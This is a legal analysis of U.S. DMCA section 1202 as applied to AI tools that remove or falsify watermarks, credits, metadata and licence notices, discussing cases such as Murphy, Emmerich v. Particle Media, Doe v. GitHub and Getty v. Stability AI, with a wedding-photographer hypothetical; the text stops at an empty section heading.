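# Legal liability for AI tools that remove watermarks and attribution

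## What does the law forbid, and which marks does it protect?

Copyright management information (CMI) accompanies a copy of a work and identifies the work, its author, its owner or the terms for using it. Examples include the credit line beside a press photograph and the licence notice at the top of a code file. Section 1202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* forbids falsifying, removing or altering CMI in ways that help somebody infringe copyright. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when the worry was ordinary copying over the internet. Plaintiffs now use it against companies that build AI systems.

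In the simplest AI case, a wedding photographer posts preview images with her name across the middle of each one, and sells the clean files. A customer who has not paid gives a preview to an AI image editor and asks it to remove the lettering. The editor returns a version in which it has generated the patch of dress and lawn that the letters hid, and the rest of the picture looks the same.

In the editing case, a user supplies a marked work and the tool returns it without the mark. Under the input theory, a plaintiff claims that a company removed copyright management information (CMI) from works while preparing them as training data. Under the output theory, the plaintiff claims that a model's output violates section 1202 because the text, code or images resemble a protected work but lack its CMI.

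The statute drew little litigation for most of its history. In *Section 1202(b) and AI*, a student note in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, Crusey estimated that US federal courts issued at least 330 opinions citing the removal provision between 2020 and 2024. Before 2015, they had issued opinions in only 196 suits involving that provision. The AI cases therefore depend on a short text that judges have not had long to interpret.

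### Four prohibitions and their exceptions

Section 1202(a) prohibits providing or distributing false CMI "knowingly and with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement". This clause becomes relevant if an editing tool replaces the photographer's name with the customer's. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended this result, which is harder than proving that the defendant could foresee it.

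The first clause of section 1202(b), (b)(1), makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI. The clause does not require publication, so the wedding photographer could have a claim even if the customer never shows the clean picture to anyone.

Clause (b)(2) forbids distributing CMI while knowing that somebody has removed or altered it without authority. Because the clause covers distributing the information itself, it best fits a tampered notice, such as a licence text from which somebody deleted the ban on commercial use before passing it on.

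Clause (b)(3) covers the work itself. It forbids distributing copies, importing them for distribution or publicly performing the work while knowing that someone has removed or changed its CMI without authority. A print shop that never touched the watermark can break this clause by distributing copies if it knows that someone else removed the mark without authority. The clause does not list public display, although the definition of CMI mentions displays, so a defendant that only showed a stripped picture on a screen could argue that it distributed nothing.

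All three clauses in (b) apply only to someone who acts without "the authority of the copyright owner or the law". The photographer can let an editor remove the marks from her previews, and so can a customer who has bought that right from her. Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, might count as authority of "the law", but Crusey lists it among the defences that courts have not settled.

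Subsection (b) also contains what courts call the double-scienter, or double-knowledge, requirement. The defendant must intentionally remove or alter the mark under (b)(1), or know that it was removed or altered under (b)(2) and (b)(3). The defendant must also act "knowing", or in a civil suit "having reasonable grounds to know", that the act "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement of any right" under copyright law. Courts have disagreed about how much proof each part requires, but the wording alone rules out some claims. For example, if a student removes a museum's watermark from a scan of a seventeenth-century painting, section 1202(b) does not apply unless the scan has its own copyright, because the painting has no copyright to infringe.

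The exceptions are narrow and help AI companies very little. Section 1202(d) exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security and intelligence work by government officers and their contractors. Section 1202(e) limits the liability of broadcast stations, cable systems and those who supply them with programmes. In an analogue transmission, for instance, a station is not liable if keeping the CMI was technically unfeasible or would have caused undue financial hardship, provided the station did not intend to aid infringement. For digital transmissions, the limits depend on industry standards and on whether sending the CMI would visibly or audibly degrade the signal. Congress wrote no comparable exception for software tools, for research or for companies that process other people's files at their request.

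### A treaty formula and a marketplace purpose

The link to infringement comes from the Copyright Treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization, WIPO (1996), adopted at a diplomatic conference in Geneva that December. Article 12 obliges member countries to provide remedies against anyone who removes "electronic rights management information" without authority, or who distributes, imports, broadcasts or communicates works knowing that it has been removed. The person must also know, or for civil remedies have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will aid an infringement. Congress copied this wording almost word for word.

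By then, a working group of the Clinton administration had already published an American draft in a 1995 report known as the White Paper, which likened CMI to "a kind of license plate for a work on the information superhighway". The draft that Crusey reproduces prohibited knowing removal, alteration and distribution, with no further condition, so a person who cropped a credit for a harmless reason would have broken it. The enacted law includes the treaty's formula, so the same person breaks it only if infringement is expected to follow, and much AI litigation depends on that difference.

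Congress also departed from the treaty by adding a ban on false CMI, which Article 12 does not require, and by leaving the word "electronic" out of its definition of CMI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998) describes CMI as an important element of "an efficient Internet marketplace" in copyrighted works, one that helps owners track uses, license works and show who made them. The report explains that nobody has to attach CMI, but that the law protects it once an owner has done so, and that it "need not be in digital form". The House Judiciary Committee's *WIPO Copyright Treaties Implementation and On-Line Copyright Infringement Liability Limitation* (1998) describes the new section on CMI as a safeguard against "fraud and misinformation" in the electronic marketplace.

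Both committees were thus concerned with commerce and with information that buyers and sellers could trust. Neither described a general right of authors to have their names on their work. Section 1202 does not cover the complaint of a photographer who objects only to the loss of credit and cannot point to any infringement.

### Eight kinds of information

Section 1202(c) defines CMI by a list. It covers:

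- the title of a work and other information that identifies it, including what appears in a copyright notice;
- the author's name and other identifying details;
- the same for the copyright owner;
- the names of performers in works other than audiovisual ones;
- the names of credited writers, performers and directors in audiovisual works;
- terms and conditions for use;
- numbers or symbols that refer to any of this information, and links to it;
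- anything further that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, adds by regulation.

The two categories for performers and film credits do not apply to public performances by radio and television stations. Information in any category counts as CMI only if it is "conveyed in connection with" copies, performances or displays of the work, "including in digital form". Personally identifying information about a *user* of a work is not CMI. For example, a picture agency might trace leaks by hiding a code in each preview that records which customer downloaded it. Section 1202 does not protect that code as far as it identifies the customer.

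The list in the definition does not mention the medium, so on a plain reading it covers a pencilled signature as well as a data field. The earliest dispute about the definition was whether Congress meant it to cover marks like the signature.

### Must the mark belong to an automated system?

The first court to interpret the definition decided that Congress had not. IQ Group e-mailed insurers' advertisements to insurance agents, with its logo and a link to a page of legal notices. The insurers then took the same advertisements to a competitor, Wiesner Publishing, which removed the logo and link and sent them out again. IQ Group sued under section 1202, but Judge Greenaway (2006), in *IQ Group, Ltd. v. Wiesner Publishing, LLC*, ruled for Wiesner in the federal trial court in New Jersey.

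Greenaway's first reason was that a logo tells customers where a service comes from, which is a matter for trademark law, and he did not want the DMCA to become a second trademark statute. His second, broader reason was historical. He conceded that the text, read literally, would apply wherever an author had attached anything that might refer to his or her name. But the White Paper had discussed encryption, digital signatures and "electronic envelopes" that would carry licensing terms along with a file, and Congress had put section 1202 in the same chapter as section 1201, which prohibits breaking technical locks on works. He concluded that section 1201 protects the locks, while section 1202 protects the data that automated rights systems use and does not cover information that merely tells people whom to ask for permission.

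On this reading, the wedding photographer loses because her name across the picture is meant for people to read, and no automated system uses it. In *Textile Secrets v. Ya-Ya Brand* (2007), a trial court in California followed Greenaway and held that a printed fabric border and a tag with a copyright symbol were not CMI.

Other trial judges rejected Greenaway's reading. *Logo Copyright Notice and Link on Web Site Constitute Copyright Management Information* (2010), the law firm Proskauer's report on one such ruling, describes a split among the federal courts, several of which had disagreed with him. The question first reached a federal appeals court the following year.

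*Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group LLC* concerned a photograph of two New Jersey radio hosts, apparently naked behind a sign for their station. Peter Murphy took it for the magazine *New Jersey Monthly*, which printed his name in small type in the inner margin of the page. Somebody at the station scanned the picture without the credit and posted it on two websites. The station invited visitors to alter the image with photo software and published 26 of the results. Murphy sued and lost in the trial court. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reversed the judgment in an opinion by Judge Fuentes (2011).

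Fuentes began with the text and found "nothing particularly difficult" about it. Murphy's credit was an author's name, and the magazine had conveyed it in connection with a copy of his work. The station relied on the phrase "automated copyright protection or management system", which appears nowhere in the DMCA. Sections 1201 and 1202 do not refer to each other, and a chapter title cannot narrow clear words. He thought only an extraordinary showing from the legislative history could have changed the result, and the history was merely *consistent* with the station's reading. The treaty's drafters had defined "rights management information" in general and then imposed duties only for the electronic kind, and the American definition resembles the general one.

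The station also warned that so broad a definition would let section 1202 subsume ordinary copyright law, since nearly every unauthorised copy lacks some notice. Fuentes replied that someone who pirates a whole film, including the credits, has removed nothing, and that someone who intends a fair use will rarely know, or have grounds to know, that leaving out a credit will aid infringement. The strict knowledge requirement therefore makes the broad definition tolerable.

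Fuentes has the stronger argument. Greenaway quoted the Senate committee's sentence that CMI need not be digital, but did not explain how it fitted his conclusion. The station's lawyers explained it by saying that a machine can read a bar code printed on paper, but senators who listed titles, authors and directors were probably not thinking of bar codes. Greenaway also wrote that the section underwent no significant revision between the 1995 draft and enactment, and for that reason relied on the drafters' views. Yet the draft that Crusey quotes lacks the connection to infringement, and its definition contains neither titles nor links. Congress rewrote the section around the treaty, so the hopes for automated licensing in the White Paper are weaker evidence of what the final words mean.

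Some trial courts were slow to abandon the narrower view. Two weeks after *Murphy*, a court in California still required "some relation to the Internet, electronic commerce", or the purposes of the DMCA. An online AI editor would easily meet that test. Crusey's survey lists no federal appeals court that has adopted Greenaway's reading.

In *Murphy*, Fuentes expressly left open whether the station knew that the missing credit would aid infringement, and whether scanning a picture without its credit counts as "removing" the credit. So the case did not establish that the station had broken the law, although Crusey describes it that way. The question about removal may matter more for AI tools than anything Fuentes decided, because these tools produce new files rather than cutting pieces out of old ones.

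### Can a web address be CMI?

On 27 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered whether a web address can be CMI. Emmerich Newspapers publishes more than two dozen local papers. Particle Media runs NewsBreak, an app and website that gathers news from many publishers. Between 2019 and 2021 NewsBreak showed some Emmerich articles in full on Android phones under its own web addresses, because of what Particle called a glitch. According to Emmerich, only the headline, photograph and text were kept. Emmerich argued that its original web addresses were CMI because they contained the article's title and the paper's name, and that Particle had removed them. The trial court held that a web address can never be CMI, and the parties took that question of law to the appeals court before trial.

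In *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, Judge Higginson (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that a web address can be copyright management information (CMI) but usually will not be. He relied on the word "conveyed". To convey is to communicate, so a court has to ask what a reader would understand from the address. Most readers use an address to find a page, not to learn who owns an article.

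Higginson then examined each part of the address, using one of Emmerich's own from pressregister.com. The domain name was not enough by itself because the statute protects the name of the copyright *owner*. *The Press Register* had assigned its rights to Emmerich, so the domain name identified a previous owner. The words after the slash, "jonestown-studies-speedbumps-safety-concerns", looked more like a title. In 2020 the same court had held that the file name of a PDF newsletter can be CMI when it identifies the newsletter, and Higginson did not want to contradict that. But publishers often write addresses that differ from their headlines, and YouTube generates random ones. Emmerich's last argument was that an address is a "link", which the statute lists by name. Higginson agreed with Particle that the statute means a link *to* CMI, such as a link to a page that sets out copyright and permissions,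 so an article's address is not CMI merely because it leads to the article.

He told trial courts to consider four things:

- whether the domain name corresponds with the copyright owner;
- whether the copyright covers the whole website or specific pages;
- whether the address is stable;
- "above all", whether the publisher is clearly using the address to communicate a copyrighted work.

The factor about whole websites and specific pages is the least convincing. Higginson reasoned that because Emmerich registers its newspapers in monthly groups, an article's address, or even its title, may have no connection to a registered work. But section 1202(c) does not mention registration, and under American law, copyright in an article begins when somebody writes it down.

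The court sent the case back without deciding whether Emmerich's addresses qualify or whether replacing an address would count as unlawful removal. Particle had warned that people shorten and redirect addresses all the time, and that the internet would become "a DMCA quagmire overnight". Higginson thought the answer needed facts, and pointed to the word "intentionally" in (b)(1) as the likely safeguard. For now, a chatbot probably does not remove CMI merely by repeating a news story without its address. A publisher with stable addresses that spell out the owner and the headline could still try to prove otherwise.

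### Watermarks, signatures, metadata and notices

These rulings make most of the marks that AI tools drop easy to classify, though a few details remain uncertain.

A stock agency's watermark fits the definition of CMI closely. Higginson listed "watermarked Getty images" among the classic examples, beside the copyright line in a book and the ISBN. He made the remark in passing, on a point nobody in the case had disputed, but it is consistent with the statute's wording. Protection still depends on what the watermark contains. An agency's name identifies the owner only if the agency owns the copyright, so an agency that merely licenses pictures for photographers may face the objection that succeeded against Emmerich's domain name. Printing an image number with the name would help, since the statute's list includes numbers that refer to the author or owner. The word "SAMPLE" alone identifies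 nobody, so the agency would have to argue that it states a term of use.

An artist's signature counts as copyright management information (CMI) because it is the author's name, but artists have had difficulty pleading its removal. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists against makers of image generators, the court in 2024 rejected allegations that referred only in general terms to a creator's name or the form of a signature. According to Crusey, the ruling requires plaintiffs to identify the exact CMI that the defendant removed. The wedding photographer can do this by producing the preview, but it is harder for an artist whose work is among millions of training images.

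A byline or photo credit counts as CMI under *Murphy*, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the same result in 2020 for a credit printed on a separate line below a news photograph. A claim can fail if the credit is too far from the work. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, the first ruling on section 1202(b), a California court in 1999 found no removal where a search engine had copied photographs whose identifying information was outside the images. A Pennsylvania court in 2004 looked for CMI in the body of the work or the area around it. If the credit was in a caption on the web page and a user uploads only the picture, the AI tool never received the credit and can hardly have removed it.

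Embedded metadata, the fields inside an image file that record its creator, copyright owner and licence, satisfies even Greenaway's reading when rights systems use it, and the phrase "including in digital form" directly covers it. The one doubt comes from *Emmerich*. If "conveyed" means that a reader must be able to take in the information, metadata that ordinary photo software displays should qualify, but a hidden watermark that only the agency's own detector can find is a harder case. But in 1998 the House committee gave "a standard and accepted digital watermark" as an example of CMI, and in 2024 a California court, in a suit against TikTok that Crusey reports, held that removing CMI can aid infringement even if the public cannot notice the CMI. A hidden watermark that encodes an author or owner will therefore probably count, though a defendant in the Fifth Circuit could use Higginson's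 reasoning to argue otherwise.

The header of an open-source code file often holds several kinds of CMI: a title, an author, a copyright notice and the licence terms. Programmers who sued GitHub and Microsoft over the coding assistant Copilot relied on such notices. The header is easy to classify as CMI, but the case is harder because Copilot reproduces fragments of code, as the plaintiffs conceded, and a fragment may come from far below the header.

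The law on links to terms of use has changed considerably since 2006, when Greenaway held that IQ Group's "Legal Notice" link was not CMI because no automated system relied on it, even though the statute expressly lists links. Under Higginson's test, the same link would have a good chance of qualifying if it was stable, led to a page with real copyright information and made clear what was on that page. A label stating only that AI made a picture does not fit comfortably into any of the eight categories, because it gives no author, owner or terms of use.

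## When does an AI output count as a work with its mark removed?

Every claim under section 1202(b) requires that somebody removed or altered CMI, but the statute defines neither verb. A shop that cuts the credit off a print has clearly removed it, but a generative model writes a new file, which may closely match a marked work even though nobody took a mark off anything. The leading ruling on such files is *Doe v. GitHub*, issued on 16 September 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

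### The complaint about Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is the world's largest host of open-source software. Programmers who publish there often let others reuse their code on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution, which requires anyone who copies or adapts the code to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI built Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests blocks of code. It runs on a modified version of OpenAI's Codex model, which learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of public code and uses them to predict the most likely continuation of a programmer's snippet.

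Five programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under pseudonyms, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduces licensed code without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it. According to Judge Miller's appeal ruling in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the programmers gave examples of "essentially verbatim" output in their final complaint and predicted that identical copies would become more likely as the model grew.

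The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) quotes a damaging concession from an earlier version of the complaint. The programmers wrote that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy, but "even more often it is a modification". By "modification" they meant either a near-identical copy with semantically insignificant changes, such as a renamed variable, or a version that "recreates the same algorithm". The second kind might share hardly a line with the original, and copyright does not protect algorithms.

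The programmers never claimed that Copilot infringed their copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the defendants, emphasised this omission (EFF, 2025). An infringement claim would have let the defendants argue fair use and dispute how much, if any, of a short function copyright protects. Without that claim, the programmers had to show that leaving out a notice was unlawful in itself.

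### The identicality requirement

Jon Tigar, a federal trial judge in northern California, heard the case first. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, he dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including those for false CMI under section 1202(a) and for distributing altered CMI under (b)(2). He allowed the claims for removing CMI under (b)(1) and for distributing works without it under (b)(3) to proceed.

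The defendants then asked him to rule on an argument he had not addressed, that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an *identical* copy of a work. Some trial courts had adopted this identicality requirement in disputes about ordinary imitation. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020), for instance, a jewellery maker accused a retailer of selling rings that resembled its own but lacked its engraved mark. The California court saw similar designs, but no identical copies with the engraving removed. Other trial judges, including one in Texas in 2023, found no such requirement in the statute.

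Tigar dismissed the removal claims in January 2024 but let the programmers amend their complaint (Sookman, 2024). The law firm Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) attributes the dismissal to the programmers' concession that Copilot modifies code more often than it repeats it. He dismissed the amended claims that June, this time without leave to amend. According to *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), a post on the AI copyright site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, substantial similarity was not enough and the amended complaint still did not plausibly allege identical copies.

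Parties normally have to wait until a case ends to appeal, but on 27 September 2024 Tigar made an exception and certified the question for immediate appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, counted it among the first AI questions any trial court had certified this way.

### The arguments on appeal

The programmers pointed out that Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical" and that (b)(1) covers the removal of "any" CMI. A strict identicality requirement would also be easy to evade, because someone could delete an author's name from a stolen file, change one comma, and escape liability. STM, an association of scientific publishers that filed a brief with the Authors Guild and two other trade groups, added that the requirement conflicted with treaties the United States had signed. Article 12 of the WIPO treaty does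 not mention identical copies, but it also refers to *removing* information, so it gives no more help than the American text to someone whose complaint is that a new file never had any.

In their *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025), GitHub and Microsoft gave up the most vulnerable version of the rule by denying that they wanted a "dead-literal match" between two works. They argued that the statute requires proof that the defendant removed CMI from a copy, and that courts look for an identical copy because its absence is "typically a dispositive indication" that the defendant made something else. On this view, an identical copy is evidence of removal, not a separate element that a plaintiff has to prove.

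When the programmers tried to make Copilot reproduce their code, the companies argued in their brief, they obtained only short variations of it, and only after typing their own code into the tool character for character. The companies called this contrived and said no real user would do it. They also argued that the case should be dismissed because the programmers had suffered no injury and because nothing suggested the missing notices would lead to infringement.

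Several outside groups supported the companies, for different reasons. EFF warned that the programmers' reading would create "a freestanding right of attribution". American copyright law expressly grants such a right only to the makers of certain works of visual art, such as paintings and limited-edition prints, and it would be surprising if Congress had used the verb "remove" to give everybody else a much broader one. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, accepted that section 1202(b) covers unlawful copying of "exact copies or large excerpts" but argued that it does not cover new adaptations, a distinction that later courts may find useful.

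Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, describes the provision as a requirement that CMI be copied whenever the work is copied. The programmers' case depended on that reading, but the text prohibits certain acts and does not require anyone to copy a notice. A reader's comment under ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github 9th Circuit brief of Doe Appellant* (2025) partly supports each side. It argues that the statute would lose most of its effect if it covered only identical copies, but that the claim about outputs wrongly assumes an earlier version of the output that contained CMI.

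A three-judge panel heard the case in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. The judges questioned how likely the models were to infringe copyright at all, according to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*.

### Removal from an existing copy

The panel affirmed the dismissal in the companies' favor, although it held that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Miller wrote that, on the programmers' own allegations, Copilot and Codex do not remove CMI from a copy of an existing work, "but instead create new works that never contained that information".

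For a claim about copyright management information (CMI), plaintiffs must allege "that defendants removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works", according to a passage reproduced in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). If they allege only that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI, they need further facts that show removal or alteration. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief for the defendants with another industry group, Chamber of Progress.

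Unlike an identicality requirement, the Ninth Circuit's rule can cover copies that differ from the original, and it may exclude exact ones. Suppose that a programmer copies a 300-line file, deletes the licence header, renames one variable and publishes the result. Under a strict identicality requirement she is not liable, because the files differ. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule she has removed CMI from a copy, despite the renamed variable. Now suppose that a model trained on the same file outputs all 300 lines exactly, without the header. This would pass the trial court's identicality test but may still fail the Ninth Circuit's, because a missing header does not by itself show that anybody removed one.

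The second result is harder to defend than the first. In ordinary copyright terms, a verbatim reproduction of somebody's file is a copy, regardless of how a machine produced it, so calling it a "new work" is odd. The panel could justify the phrase more easily here because the disputed outputs were short and, by the companies' account, inexact. It would be much harder to justify in a case about a whole program or a complete song.

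John Lee, who wrote CCIA's article, reads the opinion as still allowing similarities between two works to serve as circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and he concedes that the ruling is no "blanket defense" for AI-generated code. This inference makes sense between two human programmers. If the second file repeats the first one's spelling mistakes and odd spacing, its author probably copied the first file and deleted its header. The inference is weaker for a model, because a close match suggests that the model memorised the code but does not show when the header disappeared. The developer may have stripped it before training, or the training data may have included the function hundreds of times under different headers, so that the model learned only the part that stayed the same.

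The panel refused to consider the first of these possibilities, the input theory, because the programmers had raised it too late. *Doe* therefore decides what plaintiffs must plead about an output but leaves open whether companies may delete notices from their training files. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* focuses on the panel's refusal.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, EFF's response on the day of the ruling, Mullin (2026) called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers. The five plaintiffs still had two breach-of-contract claims in the trial court. These claims concern the open-source licences and were not part of the appeal.

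The ruling binds federal trial courts in nine states, including California, where many of the AI suits were filed. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, cited the ruling the next day in a California suit brought by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers object to the use of lyrics in training and in Claude's answers, and their motion for partial judgment on copyright infringement covers 499 works. Lyrics are short and people want them word for word, so a case about them could produce the evidence of verbatim output that the Copilot plaintiffs struggled to find. A hearing on both sides' motions was due on 21 October.

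### How an editor produces a clean picture

Copilot generated the disputed code from what it had learned in training, whereas an editing tool starts with a copy of a work that still has its mark. What happens to that copy depends on how the tool works.

In some editors, the user or the software marks a region of the picture, and a model generates new content for it based on the surrounding pixels. Many of these models start from random noise in the region and refine it step by step until it fits. The software then inserts the new patch into the old picture, leaving the rest unchanged or very nearly so. Because the model cannot recover what the lettering covered, it generates a plausible piece of lawn, which may differ from the lawn in the photographer's clean file.

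Other editors regenerate the whole picture. The software converts the upload into a compressed numerical description, and the model generates every pixel of a new image from that description and the user's request. A good model keeps the faces, pose and light so close to the original that a viewer may notice no difference, although small details such as lace or fingers can change.

Editing software can remove a photograph's metadata even when no one asks it to. The fields that name the photographer are stored separately from the image. When the program edits the image, it writes a new file, which lacks those fields unless the developers made the program copy them. A customer who asks only for a brighter sky may therefore get back a file without the photographer's name.

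### Five outputs from one photograph

In this version of the wedding photographer example, her preview also has her name in its metadata. Five customers upload it, and each gets back a different kind of file. The Copilot case involved code, and no one uploaded a marked work, so the answers below are analysis, not settled law. They address only whether the mark was removed. Each claim would also need proof of what the defendant knew, and a court would have to decide whether the customer or the provider removed it.

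| What the tool returns | Does it match the preview, apart from the mark? | Removal from an existing copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The preview with the lettering filled in | Yes, outside the patch | Very probably |
| A near-identical regeneration | Closely, but not exactly | Probably, though open to dispute |
| A crop to the couple's faces, above the lettering | Only in part | Very probably |
| The preview with its lettering but no metadata | Yes | Probably, as to the metadata |
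| A new picture of another couple in the same style | No | No |

The photographer's easiest claim is over the filled-in picture, because most of the preview is still there and only the part with her name on it has changed. A provider could point out that the patch contains new content, but painting over a signature removes it even though it adds new paint.

The crop shows why it matters that the Ninth Circuit did not require identical works. A court that applied the identicality requirement literally would dismiss the claim, because a picture of two faces is not identical to a picture of two people on a lawn. Under *Doe*, the missing lawn is irrelevant because the file is part of an existing copy and somebody has cut the name off. Authors Alliance, on the defendants' side, also accepted that the statute covers large excerpts, which would include the crop if it counts as large.

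A provider might argue that the photographer has lost nothing in the fourth file, since her name still runs across the picture. But (b)(1) covers "any copyright management information", so removing one of two notices still counts as removal. The removal must also be done "intentionally", and here the provider has a stronger argument, because a program that drops every field from every file may do so without anyone having thought about photographers.

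The new picture of another couple clearly falls within *Doe*. The model may have taken the soft light and low camera angle from the preview, but copyright does not protect a style, and the new picture is not a copy of the preview with the name removed. This is true even though the customer uploaded the preview as a guide. The result would change if the new picture reproduced large parts of the preview.

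### Did the regenerated pixels ever carry the mark?

The two sides would disagree most about the near-identical regeneration. The provider would argue that the model produced a new image, and that none of its pixels was ever part of a letter. The provider would also say that nobody has removed anything from the preview, which is still on the customer's phone with its lettering. The Ninth Circuit has held that the absence of CMI from a similar or derivative work is not enough, and the provider would argue that a regenerated picture is at most a derivative work. On this view, an artist who paints the wedding from the preview and leaves out the photographer's name may well infringe her copyright, but in ordinary English he has not removed her name from anything.

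*Murphy* does not settle the point, because Fuentes left open whether a scan made without the credit had removed it.

The photographer would first reply that a copy need not reuse the original's ink or pixels. Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". A photocopy consists entirely of new toner, and saving a picture under another name writes new data and leaves the old file in place. If new data were enough to make a new work, nobody could remove CMI from a digital file, yet Congress wrote the CMI provision largely with digital files in mind.

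She can also produce the preview and the customer's request to remove the lettering, whereas the programmers in *Doe* could not identify a marked copy that went into Copilot and came out without its mark. The returned picture matches the preview down to the fold of a veil. This seems to be the sort of additional evidence that the Ninth Circuit asked for. The similarity is also more informative than it was in *Doe*, because the marked copy entered the tool moments before the clean one came out, with no months between training and output in which the name might have disappeared for some other reason.

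The photographer's argument is stronger, at least when an ordinary viewer would take the regenerated image for the same photograph. Under the provider's view, liability would depend on whether a tool patches a picture or redraws it, even though customers usually cannot tell which it did and the harm to the photographer is the same. This objection is not decisive, because *Doe* also makes liability depend on how a file was made. But the process in *Doe* did not start with a marked copy.

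The photographer's claim under section 1202(b) weakens as the picture changes. If the customer also asks for a beach instead of a lawn, the result still takes the couple's faces and pose from her photograph. With a new camera angle and different clothes, it starts to look like one of the adaptations that Authors Alliance wanted to keep outside the statute. She might then have a good claim for infringement but none under section 1202(b). No one yet knows how much the picture must change before a court would stop treating it as her photograph with the mark removed.

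### When a model adds a false mark

Image generators have also had the opposite problem of adding marks that resemble watermarks. Soon after the London company Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users noticed that some of its pictures had a smeared grey band resembling the watermark of Getty Images, the stock photo agency. The model probably learned the band as a feature of that kind of photograph, because its training data included many Getty previews with the watermark.

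Getty sued Stability in the federal court in Delaware in February 2023, alleging that the company had copied more than 12 million of its photographs. Getty included in its complaint a generated picture of two footballers with a warped but recognisable Getty mark. Its claims included one for false copyright management information under section 1202(a).

*Doe* gives a defendant little protection against a claim under section 1202(a), because the plaintiff does not have to prove removal from a copy, and a false name on an entirely new picture can be enough. A provider therefore has a good answer to a complaint about its outputs if its model leaves out every mark, but may not if the model reproduces a mark badly. Getty's mark on the generated pictures of footballers is also fairly clearly false, since Getty neither made nor owned them. Stability could reply that a smear of half-formed letters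 conveys no information, though this argument is stronger for some outputs than for others.

Getty would have difficulty proving that Stability intended to aid or conceal infringement. Stability seems not to have wanted the watermarks, which spoiled the pictures and revealed where the training data came from, so it is hard to see how they could have been meant to conceal copying. Getty could argue instead that the watermark encourages other people to use a picture by making it look like licensed stock, but that argument concerns the watermark's effect, and section 1202(a) requires intent.

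The Delaware court never reached these questions, including whether a garbled watermark is false CMI. The parties spent two and a half years largely disputing whether the court had jurisdiction over a British company. In August 2025 Getty dropped the suit and filed a new one, again with a claim for false CMI, in the federal court in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit rulings are binding.

In Britain Getty did get a judgment, although under trade mark law. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in the High Court that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks through some of the watermarks that early versions of Stable Diffusion produced. Getty succeeded over the mark of iStock, its cheaper picture library, in pictures from the first versions of the model, and over the Getty Images mark in a picture from a version 2 model. The judge rejected Stability's argument that the users who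 typed the prompts were responsible for the marks.

Getty could win there without proving any intent to help infringement, because a business can infringe a registered trade mark in Britain without meaning to. It had to show that Stability was using the sign in the course of trade and, for some of the marks, that people were likely to be confused. But the judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She could not determine how many such watermarks real users had generated, and for two later models she had no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had generated any.

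Getty had abandoned its main copyright claims, about training and outputs, during the trial. The judge dismissed the remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy imported into Britain, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

An editing tool can produce a false mark. If a customer asks only for a brighter sky and the tool regenerates the whole preview, the model also redraws the photographer's name and may produce one that belongs to somebody else or to nobody. The photographer could claim that the tool altered her CMI under (b)(1) and provided false CMI under (a). She could compare the result with her marked original, but a misspelling that neither the customer nor the provider wanted is weak evidence of intent under either clause.

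## What must a defendant know and intend?

A photographer who proves that an AI editor removed her name from a picture must also meet the double knowledge requirement, which means proving the defendant's state of mind about both the removal and the infringement it facilitates. Two companies whose software automatically stripped photographers' details won in federal appeals courts because the photographers could not prove that the companies had reason to expect infringement.

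The two parts differ in how much a plaintiff has to prove. In the Second Circuit's *Mango v. BuzzFeed, Inc.* (2020), Judge Park required a distributor to have "actual knowledge" that somebody had removed CMI without authority, but accepted "constructive knowledge" of the link to infringement. People have constructive knowledge of a fact if they have good reason to know it, whether or not they do. A print shop is therefore not liable under (b)(3) if it carelessly overlooks a missing credit, but it might be if it knows its customer cut off the credit without permission and gives no thought to the reason.

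Neither part seems to require the defendant to know the law. The U.S. Code lets a court reduce damages if a violator "was not aware and had no reason to believe" that its acts were a violation. Congress would have had little need for that rule if only people who had heard of section 1202 could violate it.

### Photographs of houses for sale

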